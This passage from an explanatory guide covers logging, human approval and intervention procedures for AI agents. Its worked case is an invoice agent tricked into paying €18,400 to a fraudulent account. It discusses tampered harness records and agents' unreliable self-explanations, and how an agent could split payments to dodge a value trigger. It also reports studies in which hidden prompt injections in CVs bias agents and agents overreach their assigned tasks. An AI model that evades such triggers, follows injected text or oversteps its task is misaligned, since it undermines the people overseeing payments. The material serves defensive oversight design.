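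Harness records deserve some trust, but less than they usually get. Dai and colleagues used a model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. They also found unintended gaps in the records. SWE-agent, a research harness, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost calls in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

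Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. An investigator can therefore reasonably start from the harness's record, but cannot tell from the record alone whether it is misleading.

#### Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record

Dai and colleagues also altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people whether anyone had tampered with them.

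| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Untouched records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini often flagged unaltered records as altered, which makes its 85% result less impressive. The alterations were small and deliberately hard to spot, so they were probably fairly close to what a careful forger would make. A clumsy forger might be caught more often.

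A second record, made outside the harness, worked much better. Every harness has to send messages to a model and act on something outside itself, so the researchers recorded what passed at those two points. Software then compared this record with the harness's own, flagging events missing from the harness's record as omissions and events found only there as inventions. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a test environment, so the figures may not carry over to a live accounting system.

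Adding the outside record, so that the models had both accounts to read, hardly changed how often they correctly named what had gone wrong in a coding run. The invoice firm therefore has software compare its records with the bank statement every day, and a person looks only at the differences.

### The agent's own explanation

Many models print reasoning before they act, and an investigator will read it to learn why the agent accepted the new account. It may include the sentence "The supplier has confirmed the change, so the new details are valid." The model generated that sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, and it is not guaranteed to include the factors that determined the decision. If someone could edit the log, the model may not have written the sentence at all.

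Readers tend to trust such sentences too much. Dai and colleagues asked the three models to quote the evidence for each of their answers, then checked who had written each quoted passage. Between 41% and 69% of the quotations came from something other than the agent's own words. The models' own figures for that share were 18 to 55 percentage points higher.

The wording of the question about the record also made a difference. When the harness had inserted an invented sentence and Claude was asked only what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. When asked directly whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. But it was also suspicious of 5 of 13 faithful records, so asking directly helps but doesn't reliably show whether a record has been altered.

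These results concern how readers treat an agent's words. They do not measure how often a model's stated reasons match what caused its choice, which is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of the true reason.

In the €18,400 case, an investigator can split the explanation into parts. "The supplier has confirmed the change" is a factual claim, so the trace should contain a matching tool call and reply. It does, although the reply came from a mailbox that a fraudster may have controlled. "So the new details are valid" describes an inference, and no log entry can confirm that the model made it.

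The firm can test that part indirectly by running the agent again on the same invoice, without the confirmation, in a copy of the system that cannot make payments. If the agent still accepts the new account, the confirmation probably did not decide the matter. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the firm should run the test several times both with and without the confirmation, using the model version and instructions from the original record. Even then, the results are evidence of how the agent tends to behave and do not prove what happened on 6 October.

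Reasoning text is still worth keeping for important decisions, since it can suggest where to look. It should have its own field, separate from the facts that the harness or the bank recorded, so that nobody later reports an agent's statement such as "the supplier has confirmed" as a finding.

### How much space the records take

The invoice agent performs 10,000 steps a day. The firm stores 3 kilobytes of metadata for each step, which comes to 30 megabytes a day, or about 5.5 gigabytes in six months. If it also keeps the full text of prompts and replies, at 60 kilobytes a step, it stores 600 megabytes a day, or about 110 gigabytes in six months, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

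Sharif's estimate is lower still, at 10 to 20 megabytes for 10,000 records a day, because the draft replaces the text with digests. Sharif also expects compression to shrink archived records to between a fifth and a tenth of their size, which would reduce the 110 gigabytes to between 11 and 22.

Much of the full text is repeated. A harness that sends the model the entire history at every step will send the supplier's email up to 25 times for one invoice, and a simple log saves every copy. The firm can store the email once and refer to it in the record of each step.

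For a firm of this size, the price of storage is a weak reason to delete records. It might be a stronger reason for a company with a thousand times as many steps, which would need 110 terabytes.

### CISA's logging architecture

In 2021, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to keep very large volumes of logs. In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* withdrew that instruction because keeping so much data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. In August, CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published its Logging Reference Architecture to help agencies carry out the new rules. Agencies' plans are due by 18 November, according to Federal News Network.

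The invoice firm does not have to follow it, but the distinctions are useful. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes three kinds of storage:

- **searchable**, which staff can query at once;
- **retrievable**, which they can use after some preparation, such as loading an archive;
- **immutable**, which nobody can change, for records that may have to serve as evidence.

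OMB requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Barmettler (2026) points out in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that the "Advanced" level in OMB's table of maturity levels requires only three months of searchable logs, so an agency could reach that level and still break the six-month rule.

CISA also warns against letting the program that analyses logs hold the only lasting copy. Such programs often shorten or summarise what they receive. For example, if the firm's monitoring tool cuts messages off after 1,000 characters, the account number in a supplier's email could be lost.

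A year is a sensible target for the firm as well. TechRadar's article lists cases from 2026 in which someone discovered or was notified of an agent's actions 72 days, 84 days and roughly four months after the event, and gives 90 days as a typical retention period. A firm that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had less than a week to secure them in the 84-day case and would have had no logs left in the four-month case. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. The six-month legal minimum for high-risk systems would just about have covered all three cases.

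### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Investigators want the full text, since nobody can know in advance which sentence will matter. But under the data-protection principle of data minimisation, a firm should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and invoices contain plenty of it, including the names, addresses and bank details of suppliers who work alone. Published advice differs too. The OWASP logging list leaves out the text of prompts and responses by default, while according to Barmettler, CISA tells agencies to log prompts, outputs and the agent's decisions, subject to minimisation and redaction.

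The firm can satisfy most of both by separating the material and giving each part its own limits. One possible plan is:

| Material | How long | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Searchable for 12 months, then archived for as long as bookkeeping law requires | Accounts staff and auditors |
| Metadata for each step | Searchable for six months, retrievable for 12 | Engineers and auditors |
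| Full text for ordinary invoices | Retrievable for six months | Two people acting together, for a named payment |
| Full text for high-stakes invoices | Retrievable for 12 months | Two people acting together, for a named payment |

The data in the last row takes up very little storage. Twenty invoices a day, with 25 steps each and 60 kilobytes per step, come to 30 megabytes a day, or about 11 gigabytes a year. If an incident occurs, the firm suspends deletion of anything related to it.

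The digests that replace text in a decision record can't be reversed, but someone may be able to recover the text by hashing guesses until one matches. For example, there are only five million possible amounts between one cent and €50,000. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per digest, a computer could try them all in 50 seconds. The remedy is to add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and to keep that value with the original text.

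Deleting an entry's content changes its digest, so the hash chain no longer verifies. Sharif replaces the deleted record with a marker that preserves the old digest, and sets the checking software to accept the mismatch. However, the old digest doesn't protect the marker's own content, including the reason for the deletion. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem because its chain covers a digest of the text and the decision, but not the stored text itself. The firm can therefore erase the text and the chain still verifies. If the firm also erases the random value, nobody can recover the text by guessing.

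Staff need protection as well. If one person approves 20 payments a day, the firm collects about 2,600 timed decisions in six months. These would show how quickly she answers, when she takes lunch and whether she slows down on Friday afternoons.

The firm can write a rule that limits the use of these reading times to investigations, and enforce it with a log of who opens them. It can also report reading times only for the whole team. Deleting the records early less clearly helps her, since they are also her best defence if a fraud is discovered in the eighth month.

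The firm's record already uses a code instead of the reviewer's name, as Sharif recommends. The personnel department could keep the list that links codes to people, so that engineers reading the logs do not see who approved what. That works in a department of 30, but in a firm with two approvers, staff will soon work out whose code is whose.

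## Writing an intervention procedure

So far the invoice firm's rule covers only which payments need an approver and what happens if she does not answer within 30 minutes. That is enough on a normal day, but nobody has a duty to answer when she is ill, and if she discovers a fraud, she has to work out for herself how to stop other payments already on their way to the bank.

A complete procedure settles ten things in advance:

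- the trigger, which is the condition that calls for a person;
- the person who answers, and a deputy;
- what they see;
- what they may do;
- how long they have;
- what happens if nobody answers;
- what happens to operations already under way;
- what happens to other agents working on the task, and to the credentials they use;
- who may let the agent resume, and after which checks;
- what the software records along the way.

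The World Economic Forum playbook recommends a register that covers part of this list. For each action with serious consequences, the register lists why it matters, whether it is reversible, and its checkpoint, approver and escalation path. A firm could start from this register and add the missing parts, most of which concern what happens while a request is waiting or after someone orders the agent to stop.

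### What should call for a person

| Trigger | In the invoice case | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| High value, or an action that nobody can undo | The payment exceeds €5,000 | The agent can split one payment into several |
| Departure from scope | The agent tries to edit the supplier's record when its task is only to pay | A harmful payment can be well within scope |
| An outside monitor's alarm | Separate software finds that the account is a day old | Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore it |
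| The agent's stated confidence | The agent reports that it is unsure who owns the account | An agent can be both wrong and sure |

The €18,400 payment sets off the value trigger and the outside monitor. A €4,900 invoice would set off only the monitor. The agent could also avoid the value trigger by paying the €18,400 in four parts of €4,600, so the limit should apply to the total paid to a supplier over, say, seven days.

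A more detailed list comes from Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, an Internet-Draft that reached version 07 in September. It has ten classes of trigger:

- a written rule that requires a person;
- a request for help from the agent;
- a value that crosses a set threshold;
- a task that is suspended, failed or abandoned;
- conflicting laws in two countries;
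- evidence of extremely serious harm;
- evidence of illegality;
- a budget that will not cover the task;
- a budget that is running low;
- a budget that has run out.

Separate rules in the draft require a person to confirm certain irreversible actions and any action the agent has retried more than three times. The person then sees the earlier attempts, which would help if the agent kept trying to pay the same new account.

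To catch departures from scope, the draft has the agent declare what it intends to do before it acts. If the agent declares that it will look up an account and then tries to make a payment, the software holds the payment and shows a person both actions. Sato acknowledges that the agent could invent plausible reasons for the change, so comparing the two actions is more useful than reading the agent's explanation.

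#### Whether the agent can be its own alarm

Using the agent's confidence as a trigger is the most contested choice. Governance adviser Shankar S objects to it in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. He describes a confidence score as the system's testimony about itself and argues that "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor". He proposes that firms check whether the trigger, the information the person receives, and the power to interrupt are each independent of the system under oversight.

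The invoice firm passes two of these checks. Its payment gate reads the amount from the payment call, so the agent cannot understate it without paying less. The gate also holds the money. But the message in the 6 October case gave the agent's own conclusion that the invoice matched the order, and left out the age of the account. The gate should fetch such facts from the supplier database itself, and the firm should keep the history of changes to bank details where the agent cannot edit it.

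The best reply to the objection is that an agent sometimes notices problems that no rule covers. For example, an invoice may carry the right order number but describe work that the supplier does not normally do. Ignoring an agent that reports this would be wasteful. But the reply holds only if the agent's stated confidence can add a review and never cancel one, so that a payment above the limit is still reviewed when the agent reports a confidence of 0.97.

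Shankar S allows for this. Where oversight is not independent, he would have the firm treat it as part of the system and compensate elsewhere. Sato's draft is similar. The agent may call for a person, but the software must not rely solely on the agent's doubts to trigger intervention over harm, illegality or budgets. When one of the software's own triggers fires and the agent had expressed no doubt, the software logs the mismatch. The draft is weaker on evidence of illegality, where it requires a confidence threshold but leaves how to measure that confidence to later work.

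Using a second AI model as the monitor does not guarantee independence. Two agents built on the same model may both accept the same forged email. Shankar S worries that a fault in a popular model could weaken oversight at many banks at once. The World Economic Forum playbook allows AI-based monitoring but does not let any critical boundary depend on it alone. Some checks, such as comparing an account number with last month's, do not need AI.

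### How low to set the limit

A lower limit catches smaller frauds but takes more of the approver's time. If each review takes three minutes, 20 payments a day take her an hour. If lowering the limit from €5,000 to €500 sent her 200 payments a day, she would need ten hours. With only an hour, she could spend 18 seconds on each, which is too short to telephone anyone.

Over eight hours, 200 requests arrive at one every 2.4 minutes, but each review takes three. After two hours, 50 requests have arrived and she has answered 40, so a new one waits half an hour. From then on, payments expire even though she never stops working. The same can happen with 20 requests a day if the agent works through the morning's post in one batch, because she can answer only ten within the 30 minutes and the other ten expire.

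A narrower trigger makes better use of the approver's time. The firm could keep the €5,000 limit and also refer every payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days. If this adds five payments a day, the approver has 25 to review, which takes 75 minutes, and she now sees the €4,900 payment to a day-old account. The World Economic Forum playbook accepts fixed software rules as checkpoints, so the gate can block payments to anyone on a sanctions list without a person's review.

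Sato's draft would also have software check approvers for signs of tiredness. In its example, someone receives 47 requests in 90 minutes, and after the fortieth approval the time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under three seconds. The software then blocks that person from approving anything for 30 minutes. At the invoice firm, every waiting request would reach its deadline during that pause, so the pause would work only with a deputy, which the draft requires.

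The drawback is that it relies on a score combining a person's answering speed, the uniformity of their answers, how often they give written reasons, their hours and signs of emotional strain. A firm that scored its staff this way should check again whether its system falls under the AI Act's high-risk uses, which include monitoring workers. It could get much of the benefit by capping the number of approvals per person per hour instead.

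### Who answers, and what they see

The deputy needs the same payment authority as the approver. Neither should be the person who entered the supplier's new bank details, or one employee could change an account and then approve a payment to it. Sato uses an ordered list of people. If the software cannot deliver a message to one of them, it messages the next person without waiting for the deadline. The agent never sees the list, so it cannot time its requests to reach the most lenient approver.

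Assigning each request to only one person at a time is safer. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave oversight to the other. This supports using the template to find gaps, but the researchers were testing their own template, and the test is not evidence that the resulting oversight prevents harm.

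They also list what a person needs to act: authority, skill, an understanding of the situation and willingness. A firm can easily undermine willingness. For example, if the accounts department earns a bonus for paying suppliers on time, every refusal to approve a payment costs the approver's colleagues money.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary of the AI Act's requirements, recommends that a system guide people on when and how to intervene. Sato's draft requires two to five options whenever a request offers a choice, each with a plain statement of what will happen and whether anyone can undo it. The wording must be neutral, so "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable but adding "unfortunately" is not. If the agent's wording is slanted, the software replaces it.

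Neutral wording matters because an agent that has read a fraudster's email can pass the email's urgency on to the approver. But bad news should still be easy to see, so "This account is one day old" belongs at the top of the message. Sato also wants the options in random or alphabetical order. Random order would interrupt habitual clicking, but it may also cause someone who answers 20 requests a day to press the wrong button.

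### From approval to withdrawal of access

| Act | When it fits | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The person has checked the facts that matter | Pay after calling the supplier |
| Approve with conditions | The action is right within narrower limits | Pay, but only if the account is still the same when the money leaves |
| Edit or redirect | The aim is right but a detail is wrong | Pay to the old account |
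| Ask for time | A check is under way | The supplier will call back in ten minutes |
| Refuse | This action is wrong and the rest of the work can continue | Do not pay this invoice |
| Pause | Something looks wrong and nobody knows why | Hold all payments to recently changed accounts |
| Stop | Further work would do harm or serve no purpose | End the agent's run |
| Reverse | The action has already happened | Ask the bank to recall the money |
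| Withdraw access | Someone else may control the agent, or it acts despite a refusal | Cancel its bank credentials |

Pausing the agent is the right choice when it is unclear whether to stop it, because a pause does little harm and preserves the evidence. The firm can therefore let any approver pause payments but allow only the head of finance to restart them.

Approval should not override the firm's other rules. In Sato's draft, the software checks an action against the written policy again after a person approves it, and blocks the action if the policy forbids it. The approver can judge whether paying a supplier makes sense, but she cannot authorise a payment to someone on a sanctions list.

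The draft has six standard decisions: approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate, defer, and approve more budget. A plain refusal is available only for requests to clarify or confirm an action beforehand, and Sato notes that the status of this option is still unsettled. This is a serious gap for most firms, because an approver who can only name a different action or shut down the whole run may approve a doubtful payment so that the other invoices still get processed.

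Many problems also need to be handled by someone other than the person who first sees them. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop with three layers, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then watch the effect. At the firm, the approver handles single payments in real time. The head of finance and the engineers look at patterns over weeks and change the limits or the agent. A compliance officer makes sure the firm meets its legal and contractual duties. The procedure should give the approver a way to pass a problem on. For example, if she refuses three changed accounts in a week, someone should ask how the fraudsters know the firm's suppliers.

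### Stopping without leaving work half done

To pay an invoice, the agent sends an order to the bank, waits for confirmation, marks the invoice as paid and tells the supplier. If someone stops the agent after the bank has accepted the order but before the agent marks the invoice, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. If the agent instead marked the invoice before sending the order, a stop between those two steps would leave the supplier unpaid while the firm's books showed the invoice as paid.

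Sato's draft therefore requires a defined outcome for every state in which someone might end a run. For the invoice, a workable set is:

- **waiting for approval:** cancel the request;
- **sent to the bank, no confirmation yet:** ask the bank what happened before anyone sends the payment again;
- **accepted by the bank, invoice still open:** mark the invoice as paid, under a person's name or the gate's.

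A payment reference that stays the same across attempts adds protection, provided the bank's system rejects duplicates.

Ending the invoice agent's process does not stop a helper agent that it started earlier, or the timer that will start the invoice agent again tomorrow morning. The procedure should list every helper, timer and queue, and how to stop each one. The World Economic Forum playbook recommends limiting how many agents an agent may start, which keeps that list manageable. It also recommends restricting a called agent to permissions that both it and its caller hold, so a helper cannot do anything the invoice agent is not permitted to do.

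The supplier-checking agent belongs to another company, so the firm cannot stop it. The firm can cancel its own request and ignore any late answer. Sato lists pauses that cross company boundaries as an open issue.

Credentials can also stay valid after a process stops. The agent makes about 380 payments a day without approval, or roughly 47 an hour over an eight-hour day. If its bank credential works for an hour after the stop, a helper with a copy could make another 47 payments at that rate, of up to €5,000 each, or up to €235,000 in total.

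In Sato's draft, the first step in ending a run is to revoke the agent's authority. Every system that relies on that authority must be notified before it accepts further calls. The software deals with the unfinished work only after that. This order is right if an attacker may control the agent, but it leaves the agent unable to clean up its own work, so the gate or a member of staff needs separate credentials to do it. For an ordinary fault, the firm may prefer to block new payments first, let the ones already at the bank finish, and then withdraw access.

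Before an agent resumes after a routine pause, a named person should know why the pause happened, account for every half-finished payment, replace any withdrawn credentials, and have the agent read the bank details again. After an incident, the firm will need to investigate more fully before it restarts anything.

### Deadlines and silence

Under Sato's draft, if a person does not answer, the software can ask the next person, suspend the matter, end the run, or approve the action automatically. The firm must choose which before any request goes out. The draft bans automatic approval for actions that the firm classes as high-value and for actions that a written rule sent to a person. Once everyone on the list has missed the deadline, the software can only suspend the matter or end the run.

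If nobody answers the agent's request to pay the €18,400, the agent should not pay. But the safe default depends on which mistake is worse, and in some cases the agent should go ahead without an answer. Suppose the money has gone to a fraudster and the agent asks permission to send the bank a recall request. Delay makes recovery less likely, while an unnecessary recall would leave the firm with an awkward phone call, so the agent should send the request if nobody answers within a few minutes.

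Not paying also harms the firm, since suppliers charge for late payment or stop delivering. An expired request should therefore go on a list that someone clears the same day. Otherwise the firm might not learn that the request has expired until the supplier complains.

The deadline has to suit both the people and the action. Sato sets a minimum of one minute, lets each person extend the deadline once, and caps the extension at the original length. If the approver and the deputy each have 15 minutes, the longest possible wait is an hour, so a request sent at 15:10 could miss a 16:00 bank cut-off for same-day payments.

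The draft's reminders can end an approval deadline early. By default, the software reminds an approver who hasn't responded after five minutes and may send three reminders. If the third goes unanswered, the software treats the deadline as over, so a 30-minute deadline could end after about 20 minutes or less. A firm that follows the draft should space its reminders to fit the deadline.

### Keeping the procedure out of the agent's control

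These rules only work if the agent cannot skip them. In many systems, the agent or the application around it decides whether to ask for confirmation. Sato instead gives this job to a separate enforcement component that neither the agent nor the application can bypass. VDE likewise interprets the AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in constraints that the system cannot override. The invoice firm's payment gate is such a constraint on payments, as long as the agent has no other route to the bank.

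The enforcement component tracks each request through a small set of states:

| State | What it means for a payment |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The agent works normally |
| Pending | A request is waiting, and the agent may read and plan but not change anything |
| Resolved | Someone gave a valid answer, and the run returns to inactive |
| Timed out | The deadline passed, and the outcome chosen in advance applies |
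| Chain exhausted | Everyone on the list missed the deadline, or the task lost its purpose |

If the supplier withdraws the invoice while the request is pending, the software cancels the request and tells the approver. If a second trigger fires, for example because the bank details change again, the software adds the new information to the existing request and resends it, so that the approver does not get two requests about one payment.

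The ban on changes covers the agent's whole session, meaning one continuous run. If the firm processed all 400 invoices in a single session, one unanswered request could hold up the other 399, so it should give each invoice its own session. This also avoids a problem with the rest period for tired approvers. The draft replaces the rest period with an alert when more than 40% of the recent requests behind the low score came from one session, so that an attacker can't force someone to rest by flooding them with requests. If the firm ran a single session all day, the rest period would never begin.

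Every step leaves an entry in the log, including undelivered messages, missed deadlines, and answers that came too late or from the wrong person. Sato also points out that an approver's signature covers the request number but not the amount or the account. To prove that she approved €18,400 to the account ending 4471, an auditor has to check both her signature and the software's signature on the request.

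The draft claims to provide the technical specification for the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but no official body has endorsed this. It is also still rough. Version 05 lacked the text of several central sections, including those on decisions and deadlines, which version 06 restored. The abstract and the definitions give the enforcement component different names. A firm can take many good rules from the draft, but should check how they work together before building anything.

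### What the oversight standards cover

Two standards on human oversight are in development, and parts of both are public. ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, has reached the final draft stage, with an eight-week vote. According to its abstract, it will cover how organisations of every type can control and monitor AI systems throughout a system's life. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on keeping AI systems controllable.

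CEN-CENELEC's European draft, prEN 18229-3, has a more informative table of contents, which divides oversight measures into three categories: review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before an action has no category of its own, although the part on remote biometric identification covers technical ways to withhold unreviewed results. The invoice firm's approvals would probably count as intervention after an alert.

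Other headings match several of the ten parts of a procedure. They cover the time available to react, overload and conflict, and four functions for the person in charge: disregard, override, reverse and move to a safe state. One heading deals with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the draft apparently allows for situations where a person cannot step in. Another covers reviewing who has which oversight duties, which is useful because a named deputy may have left the firm. The headings alone do not show what the draft requires under each one, such as how many approvals count as overload.

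AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a guideline on human oversight with practical recommendations for firms to use until the harmonised standards are ready.

### The procedure for the €18,400 payment

| Part | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The gate refers a payment if the supplier's seven-day total exceeds €5,000, the supplier is new, its account changed in the past 30 days, an expected check is missing or failed, or the agent asks for help |
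| Person and deputy | A named approver, then a named deputy, both with authority up to €50,000; neither may have entered the supplier's bank details |
| What they see | Amount, account number and its age, source of the change, checks not run and the old phone number, all from the firm's own systems; the agent's explanation appears separately under its own label |
| Permitted acts | Approve, refuse the payment, rule out the account, ask for time, or pause payments to the supplier; for a changed account, approval requires a call to the old number |
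| Deadline | 15 minutes for the approver, then 15 for the deputy; each may extend their own time once by 15 minutes |
| Silence | No payment; the invoice goes on a list that the head of finance clears the same day |
| Unfinished operations | Other invoices continue; if the bank has the order but has not confirmed it, treasury asks the bank before anyone sends it again |
| Other agents and credentials | A refusal cancels open requests to the checking service and any unused approval code; if someone suspects that an outsider controls the agent, the on-call engineer withdraws its bank access first |
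| Resuming | The head of finance lifts a pause after confirming the bank details and accounting for every open payment |
| Record | The gate logs the trigger, each message and whether it arrived, the screen, the answer, late answers and the result |

Under this procedure, the events of 6 October could have gone differently. The gate sends the request at 10:02. The approver is in a meeting, so the request passes to the deputy at 10:17. The deputy sees at the top of his screen that the account is a day old and that nobody has called the supplier. He asks for another 15 minutes, which moves his deadline from 10:32 to 10:47, and calls the supplier on the old number.

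The supplier's bookkeeper tells him the company has not changed banks. At 10:31 he refuses the payment, rules out the new account and pauses all payments to that supplier. The gate cancels the request, and the agent carries on with the other 399 invoices. The head of finance restores the old bank details that afternoon and lifts the pause. When the agent proposes to pay the €18,400 to the old account, the gate sends the approver a new request, because the amount is still above the limit.

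## Testing an intervention procedure

In the good version of 6 October, the gate alerted a person, the deputy saw what was wrong, the pause took effect, and the firm knew the status of every payment. Each of these can fail while the other three work, so the firm should test them separately. If each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole procedure works about 81% of the time.

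| Question | Method | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger fire? | Run made-up invoices through a copy of the gate | Missed cases and false alarms | No misses for fixed rules; at most 5% missed and five false alarms a day for an AI-based alarm |
| Does the person notice and judge rightly? | Plant bad payments among the real requests | Bad payments approved, good payments refused, time taken | Bad payments approved: below 5%, with 95% confidence; good ones refused: at most one in 20 |
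| Does the command take effect? | Press stop while a test agent keeps ordering payments | Time until an outside system accepts the last action, and the number of actions in between | No payment accepted more than five seconds after the command |
| Is the resulting state safe? | Stop the agent at every step, then compare the books with a test bank | Payments that nobody can account for, and double payments after a restart | None |

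The invented firm chose these pass marks for itself, and a hospital would choose stricter ones. The firm should write its pass marks down before testing, because a poor result is easy to excuse afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says an oversight test should also measure the person's mental load.

### Whether the trigger fires

Fixed rules are easiest to test at their limits. The firm can submit a payment of exactly €5,000, one of €5,000.01, and four of €4,600 to one supplier in the same week. The gate should call a person at the second of those four payments. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, so one run per case is enough, and any miss is a fault to repair.

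Testing an alarm that uses an AI model takes more cases and repeated runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested software in which a language model sorted an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. With a simulated rule of "never", the software let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

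The wording of the test cases matters too. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched agents' logs for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading the logs by hand turned up clear ones that used other words. The person who wrote the fraud alarm should not also write the test emails, because those emails will probably contain the phrases the alarm looks for.

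The firm can also plant a canary, a decoy that no legitimate task needs, such as a record for an invented supplier. US agencies suggest using canaries to detect agents that have exceeded their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. To test the canary, a staff member opens the record and checks who receives the alert and how soon.

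### How many planted payments are enough

The firm tests the approver by planting bad payments that the gate recognises and can't send to the bank. If she refuses all 30 planted payments, that is weaker evidence of her reliability than it looks, because someone who misses 5% of bad payments would still catch all 30 about one time in five.

If her true miss rate is *p*, the chance that she misses none of *n* planted payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 30 payments, the bound is 9.5%, which dividing 3 by the number of payments approximates as 10%.

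| Planted payments | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports its results this way, but with a slightly more cautious formula. It gives zero events in 360 trials as a rate of up to 1.1%, and zero in 1,200 trials as up to 0.3%.

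At one planted payment per working day, 300 would take more than a year, and the firm will have changed the agent by then. Planting more each day would be quicker, but the approver would start to expect them. Sixty take about three months. If she misses one, the firm can continue to 93, where one miss in total gives the same 5% bound on her miss rate as no misses in 60. Extending the test after a miss lowers the confidence from 95% to about 93%, which the firm can accept.

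The value of a stricter test depends on how many real frauds reach her. If she receives five attempts a year, each for €18,400, missing 5% of them costs the firm about €4,600 a year on average, and missing 1% costs about €900. The calculation would be very different for a hospital checking insulin doses, where a missed error could harm a patient.

The bound applies only to payments like the planted ones. Thirty invoices with day-old accounts don't measure how well she spots a duplicate invoice. The firm also has to count the good payments she refuses, because she could catch every fraud by refusing everything. The planted invoices should come from invented suppliers, with a colleague answering the "old phone number", so that the firm can check whether she makes the required call without bothering real suppliers.

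### What studies of reviewers have found

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace concern about human supervisors of automated systems to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practised and informed its operator is when it fails. Later research described automation bias and the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only watch a process lose track of its state. For example, an approver who no longer processes invoices herself may gradually forget what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like.

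As in Anthropic's coding study, people missed most of the dangers in a recent experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In it, 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Nobody had asked the participants to look for attacks, so an approver whose job is to look for them should do better.

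Yan's study found milder results. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved every action separately allowed 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were a matter of taste, since 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. They approved about a third of the other six actions, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

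Another group in the same study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with other groups. Participants reported feeling similarly in control under all the designs, so asking approvers whether they feel in control cannot replace testing them.

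#### Volume and habit

In Anthropic's study, testers became less likely to block a dangerous command as a session went on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a slower version of the same trend in real work. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period.

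The agents may simply have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests habit played a part. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. If a guard sends the reviewer five actions a day, each may get a careful answer, but if it sends 500, the reviewer may approve a malicious one somewhere past the three hundredth. This claim comes from a model, not an experiment on tired reviewers. The paper also measured agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions. They agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The firm should therefore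 plant only payments that its own experts agree are bad, because otherwise a "miss" may just be a difference of opinion.

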